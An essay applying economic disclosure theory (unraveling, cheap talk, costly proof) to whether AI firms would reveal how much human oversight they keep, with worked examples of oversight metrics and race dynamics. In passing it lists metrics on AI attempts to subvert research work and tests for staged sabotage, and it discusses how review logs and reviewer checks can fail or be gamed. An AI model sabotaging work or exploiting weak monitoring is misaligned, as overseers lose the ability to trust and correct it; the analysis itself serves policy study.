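# Would firms voluntarily reveal how much human oversight they keep over their AI?

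## Human-oversight levels and who would want to know them

Disclosure theory is the branch of economics that studies when someone with private information will choose to reveal it. Its best-known result is called unraveling. Sellers with good news prove it, buyers think worse of the sellers who stay silent, and this repeats until nearly everyone has revealed what they know. Firms that use artificial intelligence know how much their own people still check and correct the AI systems and whether they can halt them, but outsiders mostly do not. If keeping people in charge of AI is good news about a firm, would the firms that do so prove it, and would outsiders then infer that silent firms keep less oversight?

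### What a firm would have to measure

A firm's human-oversight level is the extent to which people review, approve, correct or can stop what its AI systems do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two parts of overseeing systems already in use. People monitor the system for failures, unsafe behaviour or biased output, and they intervene by overwriting a decision, changing an input or handing the matter to someone else. No single number captures all of this, and a firm could reasonably report any of at least five measures.

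The most obvious measure is the share of decisions that a person reviews, which is easy to state but hard to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps), cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A firm that reported the higher figure would look more careful without being safer. Reviewers also differ in how well they review. The same study cites an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects, because their generic checks could not reveal them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends figures on the reviewers themselves, such as approvals per hour, time spent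 on each item and how often they override the machine. It also recommends planting known errors in the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

A firm could instead report how long its systems run before a person steers them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measured this for its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A "turn" lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A firm free to choose between these statistics could present its turn lengths as stable or as rising sharply. Turn length also depends on model speed, since a faster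 model finishes the same job in a shorter turn with no more human steering.

Another measure of oversight is the ratio of staff to agents. Agents run in parallel, so ten reviewers might face twenty of them or twenty thousand. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, with software monitoring every action and about 50 cases a week reaching people. The ratio leaves out this automatic monitoring, which may be excellent or poor. *Risks and Controls* suggests setting a maximum load per reviewer for each tier of risk, past which the firm must slow or pause its agents or add people.

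The intervention rate, which is how often a person steps in to help or correct the system, is also ambiguous. Anthropic found that users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Yet the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving any step also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells the product, and the data cannot show how closely anyone was watching between interruptions. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, an outsider could not tell whether the agent needed less help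 or the staff had stopped checking its work.

A firm may hold the power to stop its AI for years without using it. In *Risks and Controls*, this power includes stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking access to tools and rolling back staged actions. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the power is real only if the person on duty has the authority, skill and willingness to act and understands the situation correctly, and if an intervention that addresses the risk is available in time. For example, a stop button adds little if nobody on the night shift has permission to press it.

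These indicators can rank firms in opposite orders. For example, one firm's staff might approve nine in ten actions, spending three seconds on each, while another's examine one in ten, chosen for risk, and catch most of the planted errors. The first firm reviews a larger share of actions, but the second probably has better oversight. Unraveling requires a ranking from best to worst that the audience accepts, and here the ranking depends on which indicator is used.

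### Fourteen metrics, and the few that measure oversight

The most developed list of indicators, the fourteen metrics proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), covers only the use of AI to do AI research and development. In the paper, an actor has oversight to the extent that it understands the research process and exercises informed control over it. The paper separates oversight capacity (the expertise, staff time and tools available) from oversight achieved (what people actually do) and oversight demand (how much the work needs). The difference between demand and achievement is the "oversight gap". The human-oversight level is closest to oversight achieved, though the power to stop belongs partly to capacity. A firm with the capacity for oversight may still not achieve it, because it may skip reviews to save money or through negligence.

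The table describes the metrics in plain words and shows which columns Chan and colleagues place them in and how sensitive they rate the information.

| Metric | Aspect of oversight | Tracks automation or AI progress? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on AI-research tasks | none | yes | low |
| 2. Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | demand | yes | low to moderate |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches staged sabotage | capacity | no | low to moderate |
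| 4. Tests for behaviour that developers did not intend | demand | no | low to moderate |
| 5. Computing power needed for a given performance | none | yes | low to moderate |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | capacity | yes | low |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | achieved, demand | yes | high |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | achieved | yes | low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI output, by level of review | achieved, demand | no | moderate to high |
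| 10. Attempts by AI to subvert real research work | demand | no | moderate to high |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | capacity, achieved | yes | moderate to high |
| 12. How the firm divides its computing power | none | yes | high |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | none | yes | moderate |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do, and with whose approval | demand | yes | moderate to high |

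Only four of the fourteen metrics (7, 8, 9 and 11) bear on how much oversight a firm achieves, and headcount does so indirectly, on the reasoning that fewer people can review less. Metric 9 is closest to what an outsider would want to know. The firm randomly samples AI-generated work, such as code changes, and records whether a person reviewed each sample, what defects it had, and whether they were found during review, afterwards, or once the code was in use. Chan and colleagues also expect this metric to take companies the most effort of those on oversight.

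Metrics 1, 5, 12 and 13 measure automation or progress, not human oversight. For example, computing's share of research spending would rise if a firm bought more chips, even if it kept every reviewer. The figure in The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* doesn't measure oversight either, since it could be the same whether people read every line or none.

The permission list is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues place it under automation and oversight demand, because a firm that lets AI take significant actions unreviewed has more to worry about. But a list of actions that require a person's approval also directly describes part of the human-oversight level, at least on paper. They caution that exceptions may be easy to get and approval may be perfunctory. Metrics 9 and 14 would apply with little change to a bank that uses AI to screen loans, with loan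 decisions in place of code. The metrics about computing power would mean much less there.

### Who would use the number

Customers would use a firm's level of human oversight to choose a supplier. A hospital that lets an AI agent handle patient records has reason to ask whether anyone checks the agent's work, while a buyer who mainly wants speed may see human review as a delay. With some products the customer does the reviewing, so the level of oversight depends partly on the customer. Anthropic points out that an agent that looks autonomous to its developer may have human review downstream that the developer cannot observe.

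Investors care how much human oversight a firm keeps because oversight costs money and its level is a clue to how exposed the firm is to accidents. Disclosing it can also embarrass the firm. Chan and colleagues note that evidence of mixed human-AI teams far outperforming AI alone could undermine marketing claims about agents. An investor who learns that an "autonomous" service needs a person for every third decision will probably expect a lower profit margin.

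Rivals would look at a firm's oversight level for signs of how fast it can move. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post that publishes an internal measure of how well the company's models predict text, concedes that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but justifies publishing them by the urgency of shared safety measures. A firm would have the same worry about publishing how few people review its research.

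Chan and colleagues write that regulators have to decide what firms must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement and where to set thresholds. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for some of the sensitive metrics, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. An aggregate would help a regulator who wants to know the trend, but it would not start unraveling, because nobody could hold a particular firm's silence against it.

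The public can act on a firm's oversight level through votes, protest and the press, and its concerns may have little to do with safety. Chan and colleagues expect that strong results for AI working alone could raise fears of unemployment as well as loss of control. So a low oversight level might cause a firm trouble even with people who have no view on how it should review its code.

### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

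Since these audiences can all help or hurt the firm, it has a motive to distort the figure. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that outsiders would struggle to verify companies' internal numbers. Economists distinguish cheap talk, which costs nothing to make, does not bind the speaker and cannot be checked, from verifiable disclosure, which the audience can check, so that a firm may stay silent but cannot lie.

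If a chief executive tells a conference that there is always a human in the loop, that is weak evidence of oversight, because a firm with no reviewers could say the same thing just as easily. A firm could instead let an outside auditor draw 1,000 of last month's agent actions at random and count how many carry a named employee's approval. If the count is 412, the firm can decline to publish it, but it cannot make the auditor write 900. Unraveling works only with verifiable statements like the auditor's, because the worst firm can always copy the executive's claim.

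The audit establishes that someone clicked "approve", but not whether that person read anything. The planted-error test would be better evidence of that, but would cost more. Even when a credible outsider checks a disclosure, readers may not see all the evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to METR, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), the public version omitted some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

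### Why a rival's level matters in a race

Human review may now take more time than any other part of AI research. The Next Web reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. A laboratory that dropped its reviewers would speed up, at least until errors slowed it down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the general pattern: a company that cuts safety testing improves its own expected market position and worsens its competitors', so they cut testing too. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, in roughly the same competitive positions as before.

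A firm's choice of oversight level depends partly on what it believes about its rivals' levels, which it often has to guess. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy. An example with invented payoffs shows how uncertainty can lead firms to drop oversight. Two firms each keep or drop their human reviewers. If both keep them, each gets 4; if both drop them, each gets 2. If only one keeps them, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. If a firm thinks its rival still has reviewers with probability p, keeping its own is worth 4p and dropping them is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Keeping them is therefore better only if p is above two thirds. Both firms do best when both keep their reviewers, yet either will drop them if it sees a 40% chance that the other already has, a doubt that proof of the rival's oversight level would remove.

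Proof of a rival's oversight becomes useless if one payoff changes. If dropping reviewers while the rival keeps them has a payoff of 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from dropping them is 2 + 3p, where p is the probability that the rival keeps its own. That is always more than the 4p expected from keeping them. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) shows that the case for racing to artificial general intelligence rests on payoffs of this form. It objects to them because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, may bring less than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race. If the objection is right, real races may be nearer to the first set of payoffs, where knowing a rival's oversight level can change what a firm does.

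*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how people respond to a rival's caution. The analysis covered 338 participants who played a two-person race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but added to their private risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Unsafe play did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often, but this effect was statistically weaker and depended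 on which variables the model included.

These findings are exploratory and come from a game with small stakes. Players could see each other's moves, so the experiment does not show how people behave when they have to guess what others are doing. It does suggest that seeing an opponent's move can encourage safe play as well as unsafe play, since players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent played Safe. If firms behave at all like the participants, publishing oversight levels would discourage cuts when most firms still had human reviewers, but could speed them up when the leading firm had already let its reviewers go.

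## The unraveling argument, step by step

### Where the argument comes from

The unraveling argument grew out of a problem in the used-car market. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof pointed out that buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of better cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

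Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered another option for people selling something better than average, who could stay in the market and obtain a certificate of quality. Viscusi's examples come from the labour market, and the paper concluded that certification "unravels from the top down", starting with the highest-quality sellers.

Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, studied disclosure by bidders who want to buy a company's shares. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, extended the result to sellers of products in general. He deliberately chose a hard case. The seller is a monopolist, so buyers can't compare his disclosure with a competitor's, and they deal with him only once, so he has no reputation to protect. Grossman showed that even this seller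 reveals his product's quality if he can prove it for free and cannot lie.

Grossman's example is a box that holds up to 100 apples, where only the seller knows how many are inside. If the label promises "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague. By the same reasoning, if an AI firm could prove its exact level of oversight but said only that people review "at least 40%" of its decisions, buyers would assume 40%. They can reach this conclusion without any experience of the seller, by asking which seller would want to make that statement.

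Grossman also considered products whose quality nobody can verify but whose failures everyone can see. A seller can then promise to pay if the product fails. He found that good and bad sellers alike would offer a full warranty at the same price, because buyers would suspect a seller who offered less. An AI firm could similarly promise to compensate clients for every wrong decision. Clients wouldn't need to know how many decisions people review, but they wouldn't find out, since careful and careless firms would offer the same contract. Rivals, regulators and members of the public harmed by a mistake would also learn nothing about oversight from the warranty.

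*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) recast the argument as a "persuasion game". A salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He can show or hide each one but cannot falsify any, and the buyer then decides how much to buy. Milgrom found that the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman hides only what is very unfavourable, and that the salesman's best response is to show everything. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof was essentially the same as Grossman's.

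Milgrom defines one piece of news as more favourable than another if it would lead anyone who is not already certain to expect higher quality, whatever their earlier opinion. Few figures about human oversight would meet this definition. A high rate of human review does not, because the reviews may be careless.

He also analysed a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium (a situation in which nobody would do better by changing their own choice), the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes the hidden facts are no better than the weakest one he saw, but he never learns what they are. Customers comparing firms' human oversight may likewise look at only one or two measures. A firm with a high review share and poor error detection would then publish the review share, and a firm with the opposite record would publish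 its detection rate. A customer comparing these two firms would find it harder to guess what is hidden than Milgrom's buyer does, because Milgrom's facts all lie on one scale.

### Five firms and the price of silence

Suppose five firms sell a service in which an AI system makes decisions. People review 100% of the decisions at one firm, and 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% at the others. Buyers know the five levels but not which firm has which, and they pay $1 for each percentage point of review they expect. Each firm can prove its level for free or say nothing.

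If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average level, 50, and pay each firm $50. Firm 100 could get $100 by proving its level, and firm 75 could get $75, so both reveal. Firm 50 has nothing to gain yet. But buyers now know the silent firms can only be 50, 25 and 0, so they pay a silent firm $25, and firm 50 reveals too. This leaves firms 25 and 0, whose average is 12.5, so firm 25 reveals as well.

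| Round | Silent pool | What buyers pay a silent firm | Who gains by revealing, and how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 75, 50, 25, 0 | $50 | Firm 100 gains $50, firm 75 gains $25 |
| 2 | 50, 25, 0 | $25 | Firm 50 gains $25 |
| 3 | 25, 0 | $12.50 | Firm 25 gains $12.50 |
| 4 | 0 | $0 | Nobody |

Firm 0 never has to publish anything. Buyers can identify it because it is the only firm still silent, so they pay it what they would if it had proved that it reviews nothing.

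The order in which firms reveal doesn't affect the result. In *Module 13*, a set of lecture notes on information disclosure, Georgiadis lets only the best remaining firm reveal in each round. The price a silent firm gets falls from $50 to $37.50, $25, $12.50 and finally zero, and the same firm remains at the end. Georgiadis also explains that the price should equal the expected level because two buyers with the same information bid against each other until neither has any surplus left.

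The number of levels doesn't matter either. *Module 4*, Xu Jiang's lecture on how managers communicate with markets, covers a case where firms' values are spread evenly over a range. On the scale used here, the market's price for a silent firm halves in each round, from $50 to $25, $12.50, $6.25 and so on. The rounds never end, but every firm with a value above zero eventually discloses.

Buyers who understand the argument can work through every round before any firm reveals anything, and firms that expect this will reveal immediately. If buyers or firms reason through only one or two rounds, though, firm 25 can stay hidden alongside firm 0.

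### The general result and its proof

Suppose a firm's level of human oversight has a finite number of possible values, any number of firms can share each value, and buyers pay for the level they expect. Then in equilibrium buyers know every firm's level, and only firms at the lowest level can stay silent.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a stable silent pool contains firms at two or more levels of oversight. Let h be the highest level in the pool. Since some silent firms are below h, the pool's average is also below h, and buyers will pay a silent firm only that average. A firm at h could get h by proving its level, so it reveals, and the pool is not stable after all. A stable silent pool can therefore contain only one level.

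That level must also be the lowest in the market. If the only silent firms were at 25, buyers would pay $25 for silence, and firm 0 would stay silent too. The pool would then contain two levels again, and firm 25 would leave it. The worst firm could also reveal its level, but buyers end up with the same information either way.

The proof holds however small the gain from revealing is. Suppose a silent pool has 99 firms at 100 and one firm at 0. The average is 99, so each of the 99 firms would gain only $1 by proving its level. That is enough when proof is free, but the result is fragile because a cost of $2 would keep all 99 silent.

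Milgrom proves the result differently, by adding up what the firms receive. Each of the five firms must receive at least what its level is worth, because it could always prove that level and collect the price. Buyers' expectations are right on average, so together they pay exactly $250, the total value of the five levels. If any firm received more than its level is worth, another would receive less, and that firm would prove its level instead. So each firm receives exactly what its level is worth, which is possible only if buyers can tell the firms apart.

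Xu Jiang expresses the argument as an equation for a continuous range of levels. Suppose that all firms below some threshold v* stay silent. The firm at the threshold must be indifferent between silence and disclosure, so the v* it would get by revealing its level must equal the average of all levels up to v*, which it would get by staying silent. The two can be equal only if there are no levels below v*, so v* must be the lowest level. Adding a cost of proof to one side of the equation raises the threshold, and the firms below it stay silent.

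### Six conditions, and how human oversight could break them

Georgiadis warns that the theorem "relies heavily on rather strong assumptions" and names two: sellers always know their own quality, and disclosure costs nothing. The set-up above needs several more, and any of the six could fail in the case of human oversight.

1. Outsiders know that the firm knows its level. Many firms may never have counted how many AI decisions their staff review, and outsiders can't distinguish these firms from ones that are hiding a bad figure.
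2. The firm can prove its level, and proof is free. The more convincing tests of human review, such as planting known errors, cost money.
3. Everyone in the audience ranks the levels in the same order. Some customers would rather have a fast service than a closely reviewed one.
4. The firm gains when the audience ranks it higher. A firm that proves it has extensive human review may also be showing investors its high costs and showing rivals how slowly it moves.
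5. The audience reads silence sceptically. Customers who have never seen a supplier publish its oversight level may not notice that one is missing.
6. The audience acts on what it concludes. A client who is locked into a contract, or who has only one possible supplier, may pay the same price whatever it believes about the supplier's oversight.

The unraveling argument can fail even when firms keep good records, if outsiders don't know how much those records contain. Shaofei Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades with its own money before it opens to investors. Investors don't know when this trial period began, so the manager can leave out early losses and show only the later returns. Investors can't rule out earlier losses, however long a record he publishes. An AI firm could similarly start its published review statistics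 in the month after it hired more reviewers.

Some pressure to disclose remains in the hedge fund example. If every fund with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that funds with only slightly poor returns would do better by publishing them. So in Jiang's solution the manager sometimes reveals losses he could have hidden, though he doesn't reveal everything. Milgrom's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the buyer can verify both each fact and the salesman's claim to have shown all of them. For human oversight, that would mean giving an auditor access to the complete log of what the AI did as well as to the sample the firm selected.

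Audit errors may hinder unraveling less than missing records do. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* describes a dispute over whether good and bad sellers can still separate completely when certifiers make errors. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that they cannot. The reply is that they can, once the model includes the buyer's decision whether to buy. An auditor who sometimes miscounts reviewed decisions would therefore not necessarily stop unraveling.

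The condition that the audience acts on its beliefs is strict, because the proof needs the audience to respond to every small improvement. In the five-firm example, each additional point of expected review brings in one more dollar. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, study audiences that can choose only among a few actions, such as buying or not buying. They find that full revelation is still a possible outcome, but there can also be outcomes in which firms hide a great deal without lying.

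Their reasoning also applies to the five firms. Suppose a hospital pays a fixed fee to any supplier that it expects to review at least 75% of decisions. Firms 100, 75 and 50 all truthfully state that they review "at least half". The average of the three is 75, so the hospital signs with all of them. Firms 25 and 0 can't truthfully make the statement, so they get nothing. Firm 100 has no reason to prove its exact level, since it already has the contract and the fee wouldn't rise. Firm 50 would lose the contract if it proved its level, so it doesn't, and the hospital unknowingly ends up with a supplier that reviews only half its decisions.

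A stricter hospital could read "at least half" as exactly half, as Grossman's apple buyer would, and refuse to sign. Firms 100 and 75 would then prove their levels, and firm 50 would lose the contract. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the theory alone doesn't predict which will occur. Many decisions about AI suppliers are yes-or-no, such as whether to sign a contract, grant a licence or put a firm on an approved list. When such a decision depends on a minimum level of review, firms have a reason to prove only that they meet it, whereas every firm would have a reason to prove its exact level if the buyer paid more for each extra point of review.

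Disclosure can also fail in a simpler way. In one equilibrium of Milgrom's game, the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, and the salesman, expecting this, reports nothing useful. Milgrom dismissed this equilibrium as unreasonable because a buyer who received precise evidence about a product would surely use it. His argument is convincing for someone buying a diamond, but less so for a public that has heard many unverifiable assurances about humans "in the loop" and might give an audited figure no more attention than it gives those assurances.

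### Revealing a level does not raise it

The theorem concerns what buyers know, and it takes each firm's level of oversight as given. Grossman treats quality as already settled when the seller decides what to say, like the number of apples in a packed box. After unraveling, the five firms still review 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of their decisions, so just as many AI decisions go unreviewed as before. Buyers still spend $250 in total, but firm 100 receives $50 more than it did when everyone was silent, and firm 0 receives $50 less.

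Firms can change their levels, and whether disclosure encourages them to do so depends on the cost of review. Suppose that each point of review costs a firm 60 cents. If buyers can't observe levels, firm 100 spends $60 on review and receives the same price as a firm that spends nothing, so it would do better to dismiss its reviewers. Every other firm has the same incentive, and buyers who realise this will pay nothing for review. Once levels are public, firm 100 would save $60 by dismissing its reviewers but lose $100, so it keeps them. Here disclosure protects human oversight without any rule requiring a minimum.

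If review costs $1.20 a point, disclosure can't preserve it. Full review would cost $120 and bring in only $100, so firm 100 dismisses its reviewers even though everyone can see it do so. The cost per point could well rise, because a firm whose AI systems make ten times as many decisions needs about ten times as many hours to review the same share of them, unless reviewers become faster. If customers' willingness to pay for review doesn't keep up, firms will cut it. Unraveling would still work exactly as the theorem predicts, but the levels the five firms prove could be as low as 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0.

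## The cost of proving an oversight level

The five firms in the earlier example could prove their oversight levels for free. Economists dropped that assumption soon after the first unraveling papers. In Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia, firms must pay to disclose, and those with weaker news stay silent.

### Where unraveling stops

Suppose many firms have oversight levels spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers still pay $1 for each percentage point of review they expect, but a firm now has to spend $10 to prove its level. If every firm is silent, buyers pay each one the average, $50, so proof is worthwhile only for firms above 60. Once those firms reveal their levels, the silent firms range from 0 to 60 and average 30, so firms above 40 reveal theirs too. The cut-off then falls to 30, 25 and 22.5, halving its distance from 20 each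 time but never going below it. A firm at exactly 20 would get $10 either way, because proof would earn it $20 minus the $10 cost, and the firms below it average 10.

The same reasoning gives the disclosure threshold for any verification cost c. Let x be the oversight level of the firm that is indifferent between proving its level and staying silent. The firm gets x − c if it proves its level and x/2, the average level of the firms below it, if it stays silent. Setting x − c = x/2 gives a threshold of x = 2c.

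| Cost of proof | Firms that stay silent | Price of a silent firm | Total spent on proof, per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | none above 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | below 20 | $10 | $800 |
| $25 | below 50 | $25 | $1,250 |
| $30 | below 60 | $30 | $1,200 |
| $50 or more | all | $50 | $0 |

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the general rule for the last row. No firm reveals its oversight level if the cost is at least as large as the gap between the best firm's value and the average, here $100 − $50 = $50. The gap depends on how much firms differ. If every firm in a market reviewed between 80% and 100% of its decisions, the best would be worth only $10 more than the average, so a $10 cost would keep all of them silent, and their silence would not be a sign of poor oversight.

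Firms with larger contracts also have more reason to pay for proof. If each point of review were worth $10 to buyers instead of $1, a $10 proof would keep only firms below 2 points silent. A large supplier and a small one with identical oversight could behave differently, so a buyer should treat the small supplier's silence as weaker evidence of low oversight.

Buyers must also believe the proof. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's results that the threshold for disclosure rises with the cost of disclosing and falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. Suppose buyers give a proven review share only half weight, since some of the reviews may be careless, and give the other half to the average firm's share. They would pay $65 to a firm that proves a share of 80 and $35 to one that proves 20. If proof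 costs $10, the threshold is 40, compared with 20 when buyers fully trust the proof, and no firm reveals its share once the cost reaches $25.

Smith points out that disclosure leaves the average price unchanged, so firms as a group lose whatever they spend on proof and would be better off if they could all commit to not disclosing. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is best for society, but cautioned that this seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly that firms could not misrepresent their quality.

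His conclusion is less convincing for human oversight, because a firm that can't afford to prove its level may stop maintaining it. Suppose, as before, that each point of review costs 60 cents and that no firm can raise its level. A firm that keeps a level L and proves it earns L − 0.6L − c, or 0.4L − c. Silent firms again dismiss their reviewers and receive nothing, so reviewers are worth keeping only if L is above 2.5c. When proof costs $10, firms below 25 dismiss their reviewers. At $30, all firms below 75 do, and at $40 no firm gains by keeping any. In this example, cheaper audits would lead more firms to keep their reviewers as well as to prove their levels.

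### Firms that may not know their own level

Some firms stay silent about information that would cost them little to release. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the firm's share price but not its future earnings. In its model, investors can't be sure that the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the model further.

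A firm that has never counted how many decisions its staff review is like an uninformed manager. Imagine 400 firms with oversight levels spread evenly from 0 to 100. Of these, 300 have measured their level and can prove it for free, and the other 100, whose average level is 50, have not. Suppose the 100 measured firms below 33⅓ stay silent. Their average level is 16⅔. Buyers can't tell them apart from the 100 unmeasured firms, so they pay each silent firm $33⅓, the average of 50 and 16⅔. Measured firms above 33⅓ do better by revealing their level and those below it do better by hiding it, so no measured firm gains by switching.

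The general formula follows from the same comparison. If a share p of firms has measured its level and x is the threshold, the silent pool contains the unmeasured firms, a share 1 − p with an average of 50, and the hiding firms, a share px/100 with an average of x/2. The firm at the threshold must get the same from proof as from silence, so

x = [50(1 − p) + (px/100)(x/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + px/100]

Multiplying out gives px² + 200(1 − p)x − 10,000(1 − p) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is x = 100s/(1 + s).

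| Share of firms that have measured | Measured firms that stay silent | Share of all firms that reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 41 | 29% |
| 75% | below 33 | 50% |
| 90% | below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | below 9 | 90% |

Even when only one firm in a hundred hasn't measured its oversight, one in eleven of the rest can hide among the unmeasured firms by staying silent. Unlike hiding behind costs, though, this never protects a firm that knows it is better than average. Smith shows that the threshold for revealing is always below the average, so such a firm always reveals its level if proof is free.

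Human oversight is probably both costly to prove and unmeasured at some firms, and together these problems raise the disclosure threshold more than either does alone. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation for a market where proof has a fixed cost and some firms are uninformed. With a $10 cost and a quarter of firms unmeasured, the threshold is about 44, compared with 20 for the cost alone and 33 for the missing measurements alone.

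Buyers can reduce this kind of hiding by finding out which firms have measured their oversight. In Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, the threshold falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. If a firm uses review software that logs every approval by default, its customers can be fairly sure that it has a figure. A firm's own disclosure can also reveal that it had been withholding information. Jung and Kwon describe investors who learn bad news independently, after which managers release information showing that things are not so bad. The investors can then tell that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, an AI firm that published two years of review statistics the morning after an accident would reveal that it had already been collecting them.

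### Choosing not to measure

A firm that hasn't measured its oversight level may prefer not to. Suppose that no firm has measured and buyers pay every silent firm $50. A firm that measures in secret has an even chance of finding that its level is above 50. If so, it reveals the level and gains $25 on average. Otherwise, it says nothing and still gets $50. Measuring is therefore worth $12.50. When three quarters of firms have measured, buyers pay silent firms only $33⅓, and the value of measuring rises to about $22. When nearly all have, it approaches $50.

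If measuring oversight costs $20, the market can settle in either of two ways. When few firms measure, the others don't gain enough to start. Once about two thirds measure, the rest want to follow, because buyers have become too suspicious of firms that don't reveal their oversight. The market for AI services could stay in the first state for a long time even if every firm had the tools to count its reviews.

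The second state is not obviously better for the firms. If all of them measure, buyers still pay $50 on average, and each firm has spent $20. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that when disclosure is voluntary, people have an incentive to acquire more information than is good for society. He also distinguished mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing for sale. A firm that learns its reviewers miss a third of errors can retrain them, so measuring oversight may be worth more to society than the example suggests.

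A duty to publish can remove the incentive to measure. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes it as a paradox that a seller will decline to test and disclose its product's quality only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, the seller can hide a bad result. If the firm in the example measured and had to publish the result, it would be paid according to its true level, which is $50 on average. It would also receive $50 if it didn't measure, as long as buyers accepted that it hadn't. Measuring would gain it nothing on average, so even a small cost would deter it.

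Even without a disclosure law, a court, an insurer or a large client could demand a firm's records after an accident, and those records might become public. If a firm expects this, its lawyers might reasonably advise it not to count how many errors its reviewers miss.

### Why oversight is expensive to prove

Proving quality can cost much more than learning it. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) attribute a substantial part of what drug makers spend on certifying new drugs to disclosing the drugs' quality rather than learning it. A manager could learn a lot about her firm's oversight by sitting with the reviewers for a week, but convincing an outsider would take far more work.

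Oversight is hard to prove partly because it is a process, not a feature of the product. A buyer can open Grossman's box and count the apples, but a correct loan decision looks the same whether or not a person checked it. The auditor has to work from the firm's records, which must cover every decision, including the ones nobody reviewed. If people reviewed 400 of a firm's 1,000 decisions and the firm leaves 500 unreviewed ones out of the log, its recorded review share rises from 40% to 80% even though every entry is true.

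Counting the approvals in a complete log takes little work. The earlier audit found 412 approvals among 1,000 sampled actions, so the true share is very likely between 38% and 44%. But to judge whether the reviewers thought about the cases, an auditor would have to work through them again. At 20 minutes a case, 1,000 cases would take about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one person's time, and the auditor would still have to infer what the reviewers were thinking.

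A small planted-error test is imprecise. If reviewers catch 85 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could easily be from 78% to 92%. Narrowing that to three points either way would take more than 500 planted errors. Someone has to make each error realistic and, if the reviewers miss it, remove it before it does harm.

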